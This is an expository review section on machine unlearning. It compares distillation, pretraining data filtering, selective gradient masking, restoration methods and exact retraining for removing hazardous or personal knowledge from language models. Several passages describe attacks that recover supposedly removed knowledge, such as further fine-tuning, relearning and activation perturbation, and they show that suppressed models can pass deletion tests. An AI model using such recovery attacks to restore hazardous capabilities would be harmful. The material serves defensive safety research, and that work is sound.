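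The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion weights, which the researchers trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Their compute budget limited the repair to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train the model. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and repair, it scored 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25%, the score expected from guessing, with α = 0.6. They chose 0.25, which made relearning slower, but the trade-off between forgetting and general ability was no better than with several methods that use less compute. They also had no version of Gemma without the target knowledge to compare it with.

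### Leaving the text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained the largest language models in this section, which have 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They removed text related to hazardous biology from the training data and measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP, whose questions cover related but less dangerous knowledge.

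The filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version dropped all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's token count.

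O'Brien and colleagues had to correct the benchmark before using it to show that knowledge was absent, because always choosing the longest option gave 46% accuracy on the original four-option questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test that scored each answer separately, without showing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test and had no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

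After further training on up to 300 million tokens of related biology text, the filtered models gained much less of the missing knowledge than models with safeguards added after pretraining did. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training. They note that 300 million tokens is still a modest amount of training in absolute terms, and that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

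Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text separates suppression from absence more clearly, because that text contains little of the knowledge being tested. This fine-tuning quickly reversed the effect of circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to redirect its internal activity when it reads hazardous text. The filtered models' scores did not change. The model with circuit breaking had evidently kept knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

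Tests on the filtered models also show that a recovery test can appear to find knowledge a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to optimise a disturbance to the models' internal activity that would make them answer correctly. It was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when each answer was scored separately. The researchers suspect that it brought out general strategies for multiple-choice tests. An experimenter with only an unlearned model to test could easily have taken the higher score as proof of hidden knowledge.

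The filtered models lacked the facts but could still reason from a passage in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with the use of such passages, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection. No combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

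Filtering may also work better for preventing models from learning facts than for preventing tendencies. In other researchers' work, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without such documents.

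### Weights reserved for the target

A filtered model learns from every target document that the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, try to limit the damage by giving the target knowledge its own place in the network. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

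- On text labelled as target material, the whole network runs but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole network trains normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Selective gradient masking builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. The 2024 version blocks gradients as they pass backwards through chosen neurons' activity. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and some weights outside the reserved part still learn from the target text. Selective gradient masking instead calculates all the gradients as usual, then discards those for the protected weights.

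Self-repair should be less of a problem here than in an ordinary network, because training is meant to stop the other components from acquiring the capability. But the reserved weights must also contain no other knowledge. In a small experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder to reproduce colours and guided red towards one dimension of its hidden state. Zeroing the weights for that dimension removed red but also damaged cyan, because the network used the same dimension for both. The antipodal features in the earlier autoencoder had the same problem. When the researchers added a training term that kept other colours off the red dimension, they could remove red without measurable damage to cyan.

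### What happens to text the labels miss

Shilov and colleagues first trained models with up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured how much of the unlabelled Spanish reached the rest of the network by estimating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish equally well. In one run, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens was no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so the leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With a filter, leakage would be 100% by definition, because any Spanish the filter missed would train the model normally.

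The explanation seems to be that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the weights that already handle Spanish. Shilov and colleagues found that it changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others, even without masking. A possible reason is that a pathway that already has a skill learns more of it, which leaves less for the other pathways to learn. For example, suppose a network has two parallel pathways, and each multiplies the input by two weights, which are both 1 in the reserved pathway and both 0.1 in the other. The squared gradients sum to 2 in the reserved pathway and 0.02 in the other, so the reserved pathway accounts for 99% of the first change in the output.

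Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The training data for one filtered model left out articles labelled as biology. The data for another also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers then trained all the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

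| Model | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related fields filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model unlearned with RMU needed about a seventh as much text to relearn the biology as the model with masking. This is a large saving of the kind Ebbinghaus measured, and it suggests that much of the biology survived RMU. The small differences among the other three models are weaker evidence. Masking made the model slightly worse at general text, which could by itself slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, the later part of its relearning curve converged with that of the model trained without biology articles.

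The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small to perform meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge. The researchers expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

### What each route costs

| Route | Model size | Material removed | Main test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 100 and 300 million weights, and 2 billion in a weaker form | Korean, multiplication and division, hazardous knowledge | Relearning compared with a reference model (smaller models only) | Up to a full pretraining run, or 60–80% of one with partial damage |
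| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Text related to hazardous biology | Up to 300 million tokens of further training | A new pretraining run, plus less than 1% for the filter |
| Localisation (Shilov and colleagues) | 64 and 254 million | Spanish, biology | Amount of text needed to relearn | A new pretraining run, plus 5–6% |

Distillation is the only one of these methods that can start from an existing model. It also needs the fewest labels, but its success depends on how well the first round of unlearning worked. Filtering has the strongest evidence at scale, although it discards harmless text along with the target text. Shilov and colleagues cite 44% precision for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier when it catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Localisation tolerates missed labels better, but there is no evidence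 yet from models with billions of weights.

### Restoring an earlier state

Moving an existing model towards its reference takes less computation than rebuilding it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how close different methods come to the reference. They taught made-up facts to nine language models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each. Each of the 45 resulting models learned four facts to forget and four to keep. Its reference model had the same training without the four facts to forget.

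The study compared methods that suppress the facts (gradient ascent and NPO) with methods meant to restore earlier behaviour. One restoring method trains the model to imitate its earlier version on the forget set and its current version on everything else, and another is the task-vector subtraction used on the formula networks. At similar levels of forgetting, the restoring methods ended at a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 from the reference, and the suppressing methods at about 5 to 7. On TOFU, the restoring methods ended at about 0.1 and the suppressing methods at about 0.7 to 1.2.

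Yang and Yeung's next result undermines the measure that seems to favour restoration. They had compared the models on wordings used in training. On new paraphrases, the models that this measure rated as adequate had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them, which makes the right answers about 17 times as probable (e^2.82). Imitating the earlier version often worked only for the wordings used in unlearning. Task-vector subtraction generalized better to new wordings but damaged the facts the model was meant to keep.

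Restoration also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the target. Developers usually have one for facts taught in fine-tuning, but not for facts scattered throughout pretraining.

### Certifying deletion without a reference model

Yang and Yeung also asked whether someone without a reference model could tell that a fact had gone. Their test compares the forgotten facts with made-up facts of the same kind that no model ever saw. For each fact, it calculates

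Δ = loss in the unlearned model − loss in the base model

where the base model is the one from before any of the facts were taught. If Δ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the unseen ones, the model still knows something about them.

The test needs enough unseen facts to be able to fail any model. Four forgotten and four unseen facts can be ranked in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With 20 unlearned models to judge at an overall error rate of 5%, the strictest comparison requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so every model would pass, however much it remembered. With 16 unseen facts there are 4,845 rankings, and the test rejected 498 of 820 unlearned models.

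On models whose state the researchers knew, the test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44. The researchers then built a model that should fail by subtracting 10 from the original's logits for the answers that were meant to be forgotten. This is the simplest form of inhibition, and it left all the model's knowledge intact. The altered model still passed the test in 28 of 45 cases. In 12 cases it also passed a wider set of output tests, including one that compared it with the reference. Relearning would probably have exposed the knowledge, since training would only have had to undo the subtraction.

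Stricter output tests had the opposite problem, rejecting even models that had never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung first set fixed limits on damage to retained facts and on how closely a model should return to the original after relearning. The reference model met all the requirements in only one of 45 cases. When they retrained reference models from scratch, the loss on individual facts typically varied by up to 0.93 between copies, and by up to 2.92 in one family. A test can't reasonably require a closer match to a reference model than two reference models have with each other.

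After they adjusted the limits to allow for this, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, 29 of them from the family with the noisiest retraining. Only four passed when the researchers applied the tightest family's tolerance to every model. The adjusted limits also depend on the reference model, so they can't be used to certify deletion without one.

### Facts that other knowledge gives away

Even a perfect reference model may be able to infer a fact that was left out of its training data. Suppose the forget set includes the fact that an invented author was born in Lyon. A reference model may infer this if the retained text mentions that she was born in the same city as her brother and that he was born in Lyon, but not if the text never mentions him.

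Yang and Yeung prove that this limits any test of the kind they consider, which uses the unlearned models' outputs and the unseen facts but not the reference. Two situations can produce the same observations even though the right amount of forgetting differs between them. The test must give the same result in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The proof does not cover tests that examine the weights or use information about how the developer trained the model.

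In TOFU, for example, the reference model's loss on the forgotten answers was about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for new questions, presumably because the other authors' biographies make the answers easier to guess. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, since passing would have required them to predict the forgotten answers less well than the reference model did.

An answer that a model infers from other sources may be acceptable when the request is to delete personal data, but inferred hazardous knowledge can be as harmful as memorized hazardous knowledge. Removing neighbouring subjects as well reduces this risk, but it also removes useful knowledge. The stricter Wikipedia filter, for example, weakened that model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

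### Evidence from the training record

Some developers may want to show users that their data has been deleted. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose comparing the probability of each answer before and after unlearning. A large drop on a user's data, with little change elsewhere, counts as evidence of deletion. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested did well on this measure while also forgetting the target, keeping other knowledge and hiding which data had been deleted.

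However, the inhibited two-weight network would pass such a test. The system that Tiwary and colleagues propose also retains the knowledge, because it still contains the original model. It drafts answers with that model, rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability, and tries again without the rejected words.

A record of the training run can give better evidence. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. To delete examples, he went back to a copy of the model saved before the first of them was used and repeated the rest of the run with their contribution set to zero. When he deleted a random 5% of the examples from Pythia 2.8B's training, all 2.8 billion of the model's stored values matched those from a separate run made under the same rules.

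The match is exact only for those rules. If the developer removes the examples and regroups the others into new batches, the weights will differ, so more than one set of weights fits the description "the model trained without this data". The method also works only if the developer kept the records and a suitable saved copy from the start, and it removes only what the model learned after that copy was saved.

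The compute saved depends on where the examples fall in training. If k examples are spread at random through the run, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of it, and the developer has to repeat everything from that point on. That is about half the run for a single example and about 99% for 99 examples.
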